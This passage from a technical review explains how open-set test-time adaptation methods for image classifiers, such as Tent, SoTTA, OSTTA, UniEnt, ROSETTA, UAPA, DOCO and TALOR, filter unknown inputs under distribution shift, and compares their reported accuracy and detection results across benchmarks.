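With $\pi = 0.5$ and $\delta = 2$, a typical known image gets the value −0.71 when it should get 0. Many networks then set negative values to zero. If the values follow a bell curve, half of the known images would pass a signal through this channel in a clean batch, but only 16% do in the mixed one. With $\pi = 0.1$, 42% do, so a few unknown images do little harm in this way.

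Gao, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, blame both mechanisms for the poor results of older methods on mixed streams. In their test, half of every batch came from corrupted CIFAR-10 and half from photographs of house numbers with the same corruption, and the model went through fifteen corruptions without a reset. The unadapted model classified 81.7% of the known images correctly. Fresh statistics from the mixed batches raised accuracy to 84.2%, so even contaminated statistics worked better than outdated ones. Adding Tent's entropy step lowered it to 79.4%. The AUROC for telling known from unknown images rose from 77.9% to 80.4% with fresh statistics, then fell to 65.4% with the entropy step. In this test, at least, the entropy step caused most of the harm. Li and Shelhamer also found that Tent worsened detection on a similar mixture,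 but in their test it raised accuracy, so its effect on classification depends on the details of the run.

Random noise can harm adaptation more than images of house numbers do. *SoTTA* (Gong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a different network, which classified 57.7% of severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly without adaptation. Tent raised this to 81.0% when the stream contained only those images. When random noise inputs were mixed in, Tent reached only 52.1%, below the network's accuracy without adaptation.

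### Confidence thresholds and memories

The simplest filter is a confidence or entropy threshold, as in EATA. Methods from 2023 and 2024 combined it with protection against the inputs that get past it. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) describes one of these methods, SAR, which learns only from reliable, low-entropy predictions. SAR also replaces batch normalisation with layers that don't depend on the batch, so an unknown image can't alter the statistics applied to the other images in its batch. It minimises entropy in a way that favours stable parameters.

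SoTTA shares that last feature and adds a small memory. For each incoming image, it does the following:

1. It computes the highest class probability and discards the image as a source of learning if this falls below a fixed threshold.
2. If the image passes, it goes into a memory with 64 places. When its predicted class is already the most common one in the memory, it replaces a random image of that class. Otherwise, it replaces a random image of whichever class is most common.
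3. After every 64 inputs, the method updates the network from the memory. It moves the normalisation statistics part of the way towards those of the stored images, and adjusts the scales and shifts to lower entropy.

Besides keeping the memory varied, balancing it by class helps limit how many unfamiliar images it holds. Gong and colleagues found that a network tends to sort such images, especially random noise, into a few classes. If the network classifies every noise image as a frog, and images of all ten classes pass the threshold, noise can fill only about six of the memory's 64 places.

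For the entropy step, SoTTA minimises the worst entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current parameters instead of the entropy at the parameters themselves:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} H(x;\theta + \epsilon).$$

The method first moves the parameters a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters. This favours regions where entropy stays low even if the parameters shift, so a bad step caused by a noise frame should matter less. Gong and colleagues tested this on 10,000 corrupted photographs shuffled with 10,000 noise images. Under ordinary entropy minimisation, the gradients from the noise images soon shrank because the model's predictions on them became more confident, and accuracy on the photographs fell. With the modified step, the noise gradients stayed large and accuracy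 rose.

When the stream included random noise, the complete method reached 80.0% on the photographs, 6.4 points more than the best competitor. On a clean stream it reached 82.2%, against 82.4% for the best competitor, so the protection barely reduced performance there.

STAMP (2024) learns from a memory bank instead of directly from the current batch, according to Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*. It refreshes the bank with low-entropy images whose predicted label is consistent. According to Yang and colleagues, STAMP also balances the classes in the memory and weights each image by its entropy.

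All of these methods rely on unknown inputs producing unsure predictions, so they accept an unknown object that the model classifies confidently. Gong and colleagues found that confidence was lowest for the images that differed most from the known ones and higher for unknown objects in ordinary photographs, so the filter is more effective against noise than against new things that resemble known ones. The balanced memory is good at limiting unknown inputs whose predictions fall mostly into a few classes, but the predictions for images that an attacker had altered were not lopsided in this way. A memory can also prolong a mistake, since an F-24 board stored as "no entry" contributes to every update until another image replaces it.

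Yang and colleagues tested SAR and STAMP on ImageNet-C, with half the stream drawn from six collections of unknown images in turn. Without adaptation, the model scored 49.8% in accuracy and 68.0% in AUROC. SAR scored 50.4% and 61.5%, and STAMP scored 51.9% and 73.8%. STAMP improved detection but barely raised accuracy, perhaps because few heavily corrupted images are reliable enough for its memory.

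### Change in confidence

OSTTA, another method from 2023, filters images by the change in the model's confidence instead of its level. It leaves an image out of the update if the adapted model is less confident about it than the original model was. The reasoning is that known images in the same weather pull the shared parameters in similar directions, so learning from some of them raises confidence in the others but not in unknown objects.

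The update would therefore include a snowy stop sign if the model's confidence rose from 60% to 72%, even though a strict threshold might exclude it, and would leave out an unknown board if confidence fell from 60% to 55%. But confidence in the board in the calculation above rose from 50% to 56% after one step, so once one board has influenced the model, the next may pass the test. The problem grows with the share of unknown inputs. If the same new sign stands at every motorway exit, its repeated appearances can together raise the model's confidence.

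The results fit this account. In the ImageNet-C test, OSTTA raised accuracy from 49.8% to 56.2% but made unknown objects harder to detect, lowering the AUROC from 68.0% to 61.9%. *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on CIFAR-10-C, where OSTTA's accuracy of 84.4% was better than the unadapted model's and its AUROC of 72.7% was worse. On CIFAR-100-C, which has a hundred known classes, both figures rose instead.

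### Opposite objectives

Gao and colleagues went a step further with UniEnt, which also learns from the images it rejects. For each batch, it works like this:

1. A frozen copy of the original network turns each image into a feature vector. UniEnt compares the direction of this vector with the prototype of each class, a vector that stands for the class in the training data, and records the highest cosine similarity.
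2. It rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 within the batch and fits a mixture of two bell curves to them. The probability that an image belongs to the upper curve, $\pi(x)$, serves as the probability that its class is known.
3. It minimises the entropy of the images with $\pi(x) \ge 0.5$ and maximises the entropy of the rest. A further term rewards average predictions that spread over many classes, which keeps the model from assigning everything to one of them.

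A maximising step of size 1 on the F-24 board lowers the probability of "no entry" from 0.50 to 0.44 instead of raising it to 0.56. This makes the board look less familiar, which a detector needs.

The scoring network is frozen, so it can't drift with the updates, but it also doesn't adapt to snow. If a snowy stop sign scores low, UniEnt trains the model to be unsure about a sign it should recognise, whereas a filter that ignores rejected images would only miss a chance to learn from it. An unknown sign whose features point in the same direction as a prototype gets the full entropy-minimising step.

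A variant, UniEnt+, softens these errors by applying both losses to every image in proportion to $\pi(x)$. If $\lambda$ is the weight of the maximising loss, an image's entropy enters the total with the factor

$$\pi(x) - \lambda\,(1 - \pi(x)).$$

When $\lambda = 1$, an image with $\pi = 0.9$ counts as 0.8 of an ordinary known image, one with $\pi = 0.5$ has no effect, and one with $\pi = 0.1$ counts as 0.8 of an unknown image.

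When Gao and colleagues added UniEnt to Tent on their CIFAR-10-C stream, the AUROC for detecting unknown images rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, the share of unknown images accepted fell from 96% to 37%. Classification accuracy rose from 79.4% to 84.3%, but fresh statistics alone gave 84.2%. On this data, UniEnt therefore recovered the accuracy lost to the entropy step but added little beyond that, and its main benefit was better detection. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy was 59.1% with UniEnt and 57.2% with fresh statistics alone.

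Every batch in this test contained equal numbers of known and unknown images, which suits a method that looks for two groups. In a batch with no unknown images, the method still divides the known ones between its two curves. Yang and colleagues measured the effect on five test collections that contained only known classes. EATA averaged 41.4% accuracy by itself and slightly less, 40.8%, with UniEnt+.

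### When the two losses collide

To test how often such sorting goes wrong, Zhao and colleagues scored images by entropy and used the true labels, which a deployed system does not have, to choose the best possible threshold. Even this threshold sorted only 76% of the images correctly on CIFAR-10-C, 70% on CIFAR-100-C, 60% on Tiny-ImageNet-C (a smaller version of ImageNet-C with 200 classes) and 67% on ImageNet-C. A mixture of two curves did slightly better on CIFAR-100-C but worse on the other three, with 55% on ImageNet-C. A large minority of images would therefore receive the opposite of the intended loss.

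They also found a fault in entropy minimisation that would remain if the sorting were better. The logit of class $k$ is, apart from a constant,

$$z_k = \|w_k\|\,\|a\|\cos\theta_k,$$

where $a$ is the image's feature vector, $w_k$ the weight vector of the class in the last layer, and $\theta_k$ the angle between them. The weights stay fixed during adaptation. The model can become more confident by turning $a$ towards the right class, or simply by making it longer. Suppose three classes have weight vectors of length 1 and cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the feature vector has length 5, the top class gets a probability of 63%. At length 10, it gets 84%, although the image points no more clearly to that class than before. Zhao and colleagues observed that entropy minimisation lengthened the feature vectors of known and unknown images alike, which makes it harder to tell them apart by confidence.

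The ROSETTA method keeps entropy minimisation for accepted images but adds an angular loss that turns each image's features towards a running prototype of its predicted class. For rejected images, it replaces entropy maximisation with a penalty on the total size of the features. This should produce small logits for unknown images without training the model to predict equal class probabilities for rejected images that may belong to a known class.

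An ablation, which adds or removes one component at a time, shows what each part contributes. It also directly tests the proposal to learn only from accepted images. All versions in the table build on Tent and use CIFAR-10-C, and the three filtered versions also include UniEnt's term that encourages varied predictions.

| What the model learns from | Accuracy | AUROC | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
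| All images (plain Tent) | 79.4% | 65.4% | 95.9% |
| Accepted images only | 85.0% | 81.8% | 68.9% |
| Accepted images, with the angular loss | 85.7% | 85.6% | 65.7% |
| Accepted images with the angular loss, and rejected images with the size penalty | 84.3% | 93.8% | 29.9% |

The last column again assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images. Ignoring rejected images produced most of the gain in classification accuracy, even with imperfect sorting, and gave higher accuracy than UniEnt's 84.3%. The size penalty greatly improved detection but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, so ROSETTA reduced the trade-off it was meant to remove but did not eliminate it. Zhao and colleagues also varied the weight of the losses on rejected images from zero to full strength. As the weight rose, UniEnt's accuracy declined while ROSETTA's held steady.

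ROSETTA's advantage shrinks on harder data. With Tent on ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 48.0% and its AUROC 57.4%, against 47.5% and 56.3% for UniEnt. Both methods still accepted about 95% of the unknown images at the same threshold, which is no better than rejecting images at random. Zhao and colleagues also tested real street scenes, adapting a network that labels every pixel from Cityscapes, where it was trained, to the fog, night, rain and snow scenes of ACDC. Compared with Tent, ROSETTA raised the standard measure of overlap with the correct labels by 0.24 points in rain and 0.25 in snow, and by less in fog and at night. These gains are small, but UniEnt brought none in any of the four conditions.

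ROSETTA is most likely to fail on an unknown object that looks enough like a known class for the detector to accept it. The angular loss then turns the object's features towards that class, which makes the two harder to separate than lengthening the features would.

### Better sorting

Hu and colleagues kept the opposite entropy losses and tried to improve the sorting. Their method, UAPA, combines two scores. One is the distance in direction between an image's features and the nearest class, as in UniEnt, except that the weight vectors of the last layer serve as prototypes, so that the method needs no training data. The other estimates how much evidence the logits contain for any class at all:

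$$U(x) = \frac{C}{\sum_{c=1}^{C} \big(\ln(1 + e^{z_c}) + 1\big)}.$$

Like energy, this score depends on the overall size of the logits. For the earlier pair of images, $U$ is 0.16 for the one with logits (10, 5, 0) and 0.34 for the one with logits (5, 0, −5), so UAPA would treat the second image as more likely to be unknown. Hu and colleagues caution that $U$ is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty, since adding a constant to all logits changes $U$ without changing any prediction.

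UAPA rescales $U$ within the batch, averages it with the distance score using fixed weights, and applies a fixed threshold to the result. It also collects the features of accepted images by predicted class. After every ten batches that contained accepted images, it moves a second set of prototypes a tenth of the way towards the new class averages. A contrastive loss pulls accepted images towards the prototype of their predicted class and pushes rejected ones away from all prototypes.

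Both groups reported results for the same mixture of CIFAR-10-C and house numbers. In each case, the methods other than OSTTA build on Tent or use no entropy step:

| Method | AUROC, Zhao and colleagues | AUROC, Hu and colleagues | Unknown accepted, Zhao and colleagues | Unknown accepted, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.9% | 77.9% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Fresh statistics only | 80.4% | 80.4% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
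| Tent | 65.4% | 67.8% | 95.9% | 95.8% |
| OSTTA | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| UniEnt | 92.3% | 92.2% | 36.7% | 37.3% |
| ROSETTA | 93.8% | 85.1% | 29.9% | 66.0% |
| UAPA | – | 96.2% | – | 13.6% |

The two sets of figures agree closely except for ROSETTA, which beats UniEnt in its own paper but falls well behind in the rerun. The batch size differed (200 images for Zhao and colleagues, 100 for Hu and colleagues), but the other methods' results hardly changed. ROSETTA's lead over UniEnt is therefore uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy. OSTTA, UniEnt, ROSETTA and UAPA have similar accuracy, between 84.2% and 84.9%.

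Better sorting explains only part of UAPA's lead. When Hu and colleagues replaced its two scores with a mixture of curves like UniEnt's and changed nothing else, the average share of unknown images accepted on the two CIFAR collections rose from 20.6% to 25.9%. Without the moving prototypes, it rose to 39.9%.

They also varied the share of unknown images from 10% to 90% and measured the open-set classification rate, which counts a known image only if the model both accepts it and classifies it correctly, and is averaged over thresholds. UAPA's rate was stable up to 70% unknown images and dropped at 90%, but remained higher than the other methods' rates throughout.

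But house numbers are easy to tell from the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. In a harder test, Hu and colleagues split the classes of the CIFAR collections themselves, treating eight out of ten as known and the rest as unknown, so an unknown class could be quite similar to a known one. The large improvements in the table above almost disappeared. UAPA's AUROC was 64.3% and UniEnt's 62.2%, compared with 62.1% for fresh statistics without any filter. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, UAPA also accepted 88% of the unknown ones. The F-24 board poses the same difficulty, because it shares its no-entry symbol with a sign the classifier knows.

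UAPA needs suitable settings as well as distinguishable inputs. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, Hu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.65 for one type of network and 0.9 for another. An operator who has no labelled examples of unknown objects would have trouble finding the right threshold.

*Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReNC, which determines the threshold from each batch by choosing the value that minimizes the variation in scores within the two resulting groups. Lin and colleagues prefer this to UniEnt's bell curves because the scores they measured were not symmetric.

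Their main idea comes from neural collapse, a pattern that appears in classifiers after long training. The features of each class contract to a single point, and the class averages spread out as evenly as possible around their common centre. With $K$ classes, the cosine between any two class averages, measured from that centre, is $-1/(K-1)$, which for ten classes means an angle of about 96 degrees. The weight vectors of the last layer align with the class averages, which justifies using the weight vectors as prototypes if the network comes close enough to this ideal.

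Snow moves the features, so the old directions no longer fit. ReNC tries to restore the pattern under the new conditions. It lowers the entropy of accepted images, pulls them towards the nearest prototype and encourages their average prediction to spread evenly over the classes. Then it moves the prototypes too. If a share $f_j$ of the accepted images belongs to class $j$, with features averaging $\bar c_j$, the new prototype is

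$$c_j^{\text{new}} = \kappa_j\, c_j + (1-\kappa_j)\,\bar c_j, \qquad \kappa_j = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \eta f_j},$$

where $\rho$ and $\eta$ control the speed. With $\rho = \eta$, a class that supplies half the accepted images moves a third of the way to its new average, while a class absent from the batch stays where it is. Lin and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on five collections of shifted images, in streams with equal numbers of known and unknown images.

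ReNC sorts each new batch with the prototypes it has just moved, so it can follow a lasting change in appearance that UniEnt's frozen score cannot. But any F-24 boards that it accepts as "no entry" pull that prototype towards themselves, and later boards then score as more familiar. UAPA avoids this loop because it sorts with fixed weight vectors and uses its moving prototypes only for learning. Another weakness of ReNC is its assumption that all classes appear equally often. A car on a motorway may encounter little besides speed limit signs for an hour, and ReNC would then push some correct predictions towards other signs.

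### Correcting features instead of weights

Yang and colleagues start from the observation that known and unknown objects in the same scene share the same bad weather. If a method could estimate the effect of the fog and subtract it, both would be easier to judge: a known sign would look like itself again, and an unknown one would look clearly different from every known class. Their method DOCO leaves the original weights frozen. It uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence of vectors, and it inserts eight extra vectors, called prompts, into that sequence. Only the prompts change:

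1. DOCO runs the batch through the network with the current prompts. It measures how far each image's features point away from the nearest class and splits the batch into two clusters.
2. It treats the closer cluster as known. With one gradient step on these images, it adjusts the prompts so that the mean and standard deviation of their features come closer to those of 300 images from the original domain.
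3. It runs the other cluster through the network again with the new prompts and scores those images afterwards. This can rescue snowy known signs that ended up in the wrong cluster.

Matching the statistics too closely could also do harm, because the average features of a batch containing only cats and dogs should differ from those of a collection with a thousand classes. DOCO therefore penalises changes in how similar the images of a batch are to each other.

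On the ImageNet-C stream described above, DOCO reached 61.5% accuracy and 82.7% AUROC, compared with 57.8% and 77.0% for the next best method, UniEnt+ combined with EATA. Plain Tent fell to 22.4% and 50.9%. All methods had to keep the settings chosen on the first corruption and the first collection of unknown inputs, which is closer to real use than tuning for each case separately. On LAION-C, a newer collection with stronger artificial distortions, DOCO's accuracy was only 25.4%, compared with 16.2% for the unadapted model.

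DOCO's ablation raises doubts about how much the filter itself contributes. Yang and colleagues used the H-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and AUROC, which was 56.4% without adaptation and 70.1% for the full method. The score was 67.6% when the prompts learned from all images, with neither the split nor the second run. Adding only the split lowered it to 65.9%. In a version that changed normalisation layers instead of prompts, adding the split raised the score from 62.5% to 63.9%. The split alone therefore had mixed effects, and in the prompt version it helped only when the rejected images also received the correction.

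DOCO relies on all images in a batch having the same kind of shift. If a batch combined frames from a foggy camera and a clear one, a correction learned from one set would be wrong for the other.

*Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026), by the same three authors, goes further with TALOR, a method that trains nothing by gradient descent. TALOR corrects each feature vector just before the last layer, which amplifies some directions in feature space much more than others. If the layer multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 1, a drift of 0.1 shifts the logits by 1 along the first and by 0.1 along the second. The strongly amplified directions are called principal, and the rest are called the tail. Only drift along the principal directions affects the predictions much, but the tail also reacts to fog or blur, so it can serve as a gauge of drift.

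For each batch, TALOR computes the average principal coordinates and fits a linear regression that predicts the principal coordinates from the tail coordinates. If a tail coordinate 0.2 above average usually goes with a principal coordinate 0.1 above average, TALOR treats that 0.1 as an effect of the shift. It subtracts both the average and the predicted deviation, then passes the corrected features to the unchanged last layer. It keeps separate averages and regressions for probable known and unknown images, and weights each image between the two groups by the size of its tail coordinates.

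An unknown image can still distort these running estimates, but only temporarily. Each new batch contributes a tenth of the estimate, so an old batch loses nine tenths of its influence within 22 batches. The method would fail on images whose tail coordinates vary with their content as well as with the weather, because it would subtract part of what distinguishes one class from another. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

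On ImageNet-C with half the stream unknown, adding TALOR to an unadapted network raised accuracy from 49.8% to 55.9%, AUROC from 68.0% to 83.5%, and the H-score from 56.4% to 66.1%. In the same comparison, UniEnt had an H-score of 63.9% and took 2.5 times as long as TALOR. Combining TALOR with COME, a more cautious form of entropy minimisation, raised the H-score to 68.4%. The main comparison does not include DOCO, whose 70.1% comes from a different set of runs. Results can differ widely between such sets. EATA's average accuracy on nominally the same test was 52.9% in the DOCO experiments and 45.5% in the TALOR experiments.

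Yang and colleagues also measured what perfect knowledge of the unknown images would be worth to TALOR. They ran it on the otherwise unadapted network with a single correction for all images, with the estimated sorting, and with sorting by the true labels:

| Sorting of known and unknown images | Accuracy | AUROC | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 82.4% | 65.4% |
| Estimated from each batch | 55.9% | 83.5% | 66.1% |
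| By the true labels | 55.7% | 86.3% | 66.9% |

Even an error-free filter would have improved only TALOR's detection of unknown images and left its accuracy unchanged. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on how much unknown inputs can harm the learning rule it protects. Tent takes a gradient step on every confident-looking mistake, and filtering raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by more than five points.

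## How well the filters work when tested

Most published figures on these filters come from papers promoting their own filters. Li and Shelhamer (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) instead compared several existing filters under the same conditions. Shelhamer also co-authored Tent, their unfiltered baseline. They tested the assumption that a detector stays reliable while the model changes.

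The tests covered SAR, SoTTA, OSTTA, UniEnt and its softer variant UniEnt+, on streams in which half of every batch was usually unknown images. In the smaller test, the known images came from CIFAR-10-C. The far unknowns were house numbers, which look nothing like the known classes, and the near unknowns were photographs from CIFAR-100-C, which are much closer to them. In the larger test, the known images came from ImageNet-C. The near unknowns were related objects from ImageNet-O, such as garlic bread, and the far unknowns were textures, such as cracked mud. Every image had one of fifteen artificial corruptions at its strongest level. The model started afresh for each corruption on CIFAR-10-C, but continued through all fifteen without a reset on ImageNet-C.

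### Accuracy up, detection down

With house numbers as the unknown images, every method improved accuracy on the known ones, but their effects on detection differed widely:

| Method | Accuracy on known images | AUROC | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 77.9% | 79.5% |
| Tent | 85.3% | 70.0% | 82.7% |
| SoTTA | 86.3% | 68.1% | 88.8% |
| OSTTA | 85.1% | 74.5% | 79.9% |
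| SAR | 85.5% | 80.9% | 75.2% |
| UniEnt | 84.6% | 87.2% | 61.3% |

The last column assumes a threshold that accepts 95% of the known images. SoTTA had the best accuracy but the worst detection. It was even more confident about the house numbers than Tent was.

Much of the gain in accuracy needs no learning step. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, updating only the normalisation statistics gave 84.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 80.4%, almost the same as their unadapted model. Compared with those results, Tent's entropy step raised accuracy by about one point and lowered AUROC by ten.

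The resets also limited the damage. When Hu and colleagues ran SAR through all fifteen corruptions without a reset, using smaller batches, it reached only 78.4% accuracy and 66.2% AUROC. UniEnt did better without resets, with an AUROC of about 92%. Lowering the entropy of unknown images does more harm the longer it continues, while raising it seems to take time to work fully.

### What the filters let through

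Li and Shelhamer also checked each filter's decisions on the house-number mixture. A known image counts as correct only if the filter accepts it and the model assigns the right class, while an unknown image counts as correct if the filter rejects it. Tent, which accepts everything, therefore scores 85.3% on known images and 0% on unknown ones.

The last column of the next table is calculated from the other two. It is a range because the published figures don't show how many misclassified known images each filter accepted.

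| Filter | Known images accepted and classified correctly | Unknown images rejected | Share of accepted images that are unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSTTA | 52.0% | 52.6% | 41–48% |
| SoTTA | 61.4% | 68.0% | 30–34% |
| UniEnt | 68.5% | 77.0% | 21–25% |
| SAR | 81.9% | 9.0% | 49–53% |

Without a filter, half of the images the model learns from would belong to unknown classes. UniEnt roughly halves that share, OSTTA reduces it slightly, and SAR, which was not designed for unknown classes, leaves it about the same. SoTTA's balanced memory may reduce the share further after the images pass its filter.

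The filters also exclude many useful images. OSTTA rejected about 39% of the known images that the model could classify correctly, and UniEnt rejected about 19%.

For comparison, Li and Shelhamer looked for the threshold on the entropy of each adapted model's predictions that gave the best mixed accuracy, the average of the scores on known and unknown images. This simple threshold reached 67.3% for OSTTA and 77.4% for UniEnt, while the methods' own filters reached 52.3% and 72.8%. The exception was SoTTA, whose own filter, a threshold on maximum probability, reached 64.7%, while the best threshold they found on the same kind of score reached only 56.7%. They don't explain this discrepancy. Perhaps the filter and the evaluation scored the images at different points in the adaptation.

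Finding such a threshold takes labelled examples, though not of the exact corruption, since choosing it on four other corruptions gave the same result. Mixed accuracy also gives both groups equal weight, however rare unknown images are in practice. UniEnt's best threshold rejected 89.5% of the unknown images but lowered accuracy on the known ones from 84.6% to 65.2%. If $w$ is the share of unknown images and all mistakes cost the same, rejection increases the number of correct decisions only when

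$$0.895\,w > (0.846 - 0.652)(1-w),$$

which means when $w$ exceeds about 18%. If one image in a hundred is unknown, accepting an unknown image would have to cost more than 21 times as much as losing a correct answer on a known one. This assumes that the rates measured on an evenly mixed stream would stay the same on a cleaner one.

### Near and far unknown classes

Unknown classes that resembled the known ones did less damage to Tent than dissimilar ones, even though they are harder to filter out. AUROC was 77.6% without adaptation. With Tent, it was 77.0% when the unknown images came from CIFAR-100-C, whose classes resemble the known ones, and 70.0% when they were house numbers. Tent's accuracy on the known images was 87.9% in a stream without unknown images, 87.2% with CIFAR-100-C and 85.3% with house numbers. Li and Shelhamer suggest that learning from similar images may transfer to the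 known ones, or at least not interfere with them. For example, a photograph of an unknown animal under heavy noise still contains information about how noise affects animal photographs.

Filtering therefore helped less on near unknowns. UniEnt's AUROC was 81.5%, 4.5 points above Tent's, whereas on house numbers it led by 17 points. At the best entropy threshold, UniEnt also rejected fewer of the near unknowns, 84.6% compared with 89.5% of the house numbers. The paper describes this decline as common to all methods, but in its tables Tent and SoTTA rejected near unknowns more often than far ones.

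UniEnt did worst on the stream with only known classes, where there was nothing to filter but UniEnt still split it into two groups. Its accuracy there was 83.8%, about four points below Tent's.

Two later sets of experiments agree that far unknowns do more damage. In the runs by Hu and colleagues, Tent's AUROC was 12.6 points below that of fresh statistics alone when the unknown images were house numbers, but only 0.9 points below when the unknown classes came from the same CIFAR collections as the known ones. Yang and colleagues tested a vision transformer on ImageNet-C with six collections of unknown images:

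| Unknown images | AUROC without adaptation | AUROC with SAR | AUROC with OSTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 78.6% | 48.5% | 66.6% |
| SUN | 71.4% | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Textures | 70.6% | 46.2% | 55.7% |
| Places365 | 66.9% | 55.7% | 59.8% |
| NINCO | 64.5% | 65.9% | 67.3% |
| SSB-Hard | 56.2% | 62.7% | 62.7% |

Both methods worsened detection on the four collections where it had worked best and improved it on the two where it had worked worst. Adaptation may therefore be riskiest for an operator who has tested the detector before deployment and found it reliable.

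### Results on ImageNet-C

On ImageNet-C with near unknowns from ImageNet-O, Li and Shelhamer varied the share of unknown images in each batch. All methods used a ResNet-50, a common image classifier:

| Method | Accuracy at 25%, 50% and 75% unknown | AUROC at 25%, 50% and 75% unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.2%, 18.2%, 18.2% | 43.5%, 43.5%, 43.5% |
| Tent | 7.2%, 5.6%, 4.0% | 45.2%, 42.7%, 39.2% |
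| SoTTA | 4.8%, 3.9%, 2.7% | 47.0%, 47.1%, 42.2% |
| OSTTA | 40.1%, 38.3%, 35.0% | 43.8%, 43.0%, 41.9% |
| UniEnt | 36.7%, 35.5%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 50.1%, 53.6% |
| SAR with batch normalisation | 29.6%, 26.3%, 18.4% | 41.4%, 41.0%, 43.8% |
| SAR with group normalisation | 35.3%, 30.2%, 28.7% | 51.3%, 51.7%, 52.9% |

Every method that adapted became less accurate as the share of unknown images rose. Detection was close to guessing throughout, though UniEnt's AUROC increased with the share.

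The unadapted model already had an AUROC of 43.5%, so adaptation did not cause the poor detection here. The model tended to be more confident about unknown objects than about corrupted images of known ones. Zhao and colleagues also found near-chance detection on ImageNet-O, which comes from the 2021 paper *Natural adversarial examples*. Their unadapted ResNet-50, which had received different training, had an AUROC of 49.6%. Yang and colleagues tested a vision transformer that averaged 68.0% over their six collections without adaptation and 76.7% with UniEnt, so the near-chance results apply to a particular combination of networks and unknown images and may not hold for ImageNet-C in general.

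OSTTA more than doubled the unadapted model's accuracy even though its confidence scores could not separate known from unknown images. On a stream with no unknown images, OSTTA reached 40.6% accuracy while Tent collapsed to 9.6%, which suggests why. Most of OSTTA's advantage over Tent must have come from avoiding bad updates on known images. Adding near unknowns lowered OSTTA's accuracy by 2.3 points, and adding textures lowered it by 5.4. Tent's collapse depends on the setup, since Tent reached 45.8% accuracy in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues.

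Another test used ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The unknown images again came from ImageNet-O. SoTTA, which had made the model nearly useless on ImageNet-C, now had the best AUROC by far, 78.0%, with an accuracy of 38.8%. UniEnt, the filter a designer would have chosen from the house-number results, had a similar accuracy of 39.5%, but its AUROC was only 39.2%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

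### Mixed batches, bursts and normalisation

In use, unknown objects may arrive together, for example when a car passes a building site full of unfamiliar boards. Li and Shelhamer simulated this by inserting one, two or three batches of only unknown images after each batch of known ones. Results declined only slightly as more unknown batches were added. They concluded that methods are highly sensitive to unknown images mixed into the same batch as known ones, but largely insensitive to unknown images in separate batches.

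Their figures support this only weakly. One, two and three unknown batches per known batch correspond to unknown shares of 50%, 67% and 75%, whereas the experiment with mixed batches started at 25%. The fairer comparison is between streams with the same share. At 75%, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy, mixed batches | Accuracy, separate batches | AUROC, mixed batches | AUROC, separate batches |
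|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 4.0% | 4.8% | 39.2% | 34.5% |
| OSTTA | 35.0% | 35.1% | 41.9% | 38.8% |
| UniEnt | 32.4% | 32.5% | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| SAR with batch normalisation | 18.4% | 19.2% | 43.8% | 36.7% |
| SAR with group normalisation | 28.7% | 31.4% | 52.9% | 47.6% |

Separating the batches barely changed accuracy for OSTTA and UniEnt, and it made detection worse for all five. At 50%, it lowered the accuracy of SAR with batch normalisation from 26.3% to 13.9%. Only SAR with group normalisation became clearly more accurate.

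Separating known and unknown images into different batches should help in one way, because the unknown images cannot then distort the normalisation statistics of the known ones. But the model still takes gradient steps on the unknown images. Li and Shelhamer found that in a stream with two unknown batches per known batch, the loss fell on average by 0.018 for unknown images and by 0.004 for known ones, with large variation in both groups. The model was therefore becoming more confident about objects it could not classify correctly.

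Group normalisation and layer normalisation avoid contaminated statistics because they do not depend on the batch. The paper names layer normalisation as the more stable of the two in its discussion, but group normalisation in its conclusion. In its tables, SAR's accuracy varied by 11.2 points across the three unknown shares with batch normalisation, 6.6 with group normalisation and 1.9 with layer normalisation. Layer normalisation was therefore the most stable in this test, but it was part of a vision transformer while the other two were in ResNets, so the difference could come from the rest of the network.

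In the test with bursts, the network with group normalisation had an accuracy of 31.4% at every burst length, and all its detection measures were also identical to a tenth of a point. This may be because the model hardly changed during the test. A result for the same network without adaptation would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give one.

### Letting the model reject every class

Li and Shelhamer also tried changing the model's output instead of adding a filter. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the known classes, so one of them always leads. They replaced it with a separate sigmoid for each class,

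$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}},$$

which allows all the probabilities to be low. For an image with logits −3, −4 and −5, softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%, but the sigmoids give 5%, 2% and 1%.

The change also affects what happens when the model minimises entropy. For a single yes-or-no decision with probability $p$ and logit $z$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z} = -z\,p\,(1-p).$$

A descent step therefore raises positive logits and lowers negative ones. If an F-24 board produces only negative logits, the step makes the model more certain that the board is none of the signs it knows. With softmax, the step would instead strengthen the leading class. But with sigmoid outputs, the step also pushes a snow-covered stop sign towards rejection if the model gives it a 40% probability of being a stop sign, which might explain why these outputs sometimes reduce accuracy.

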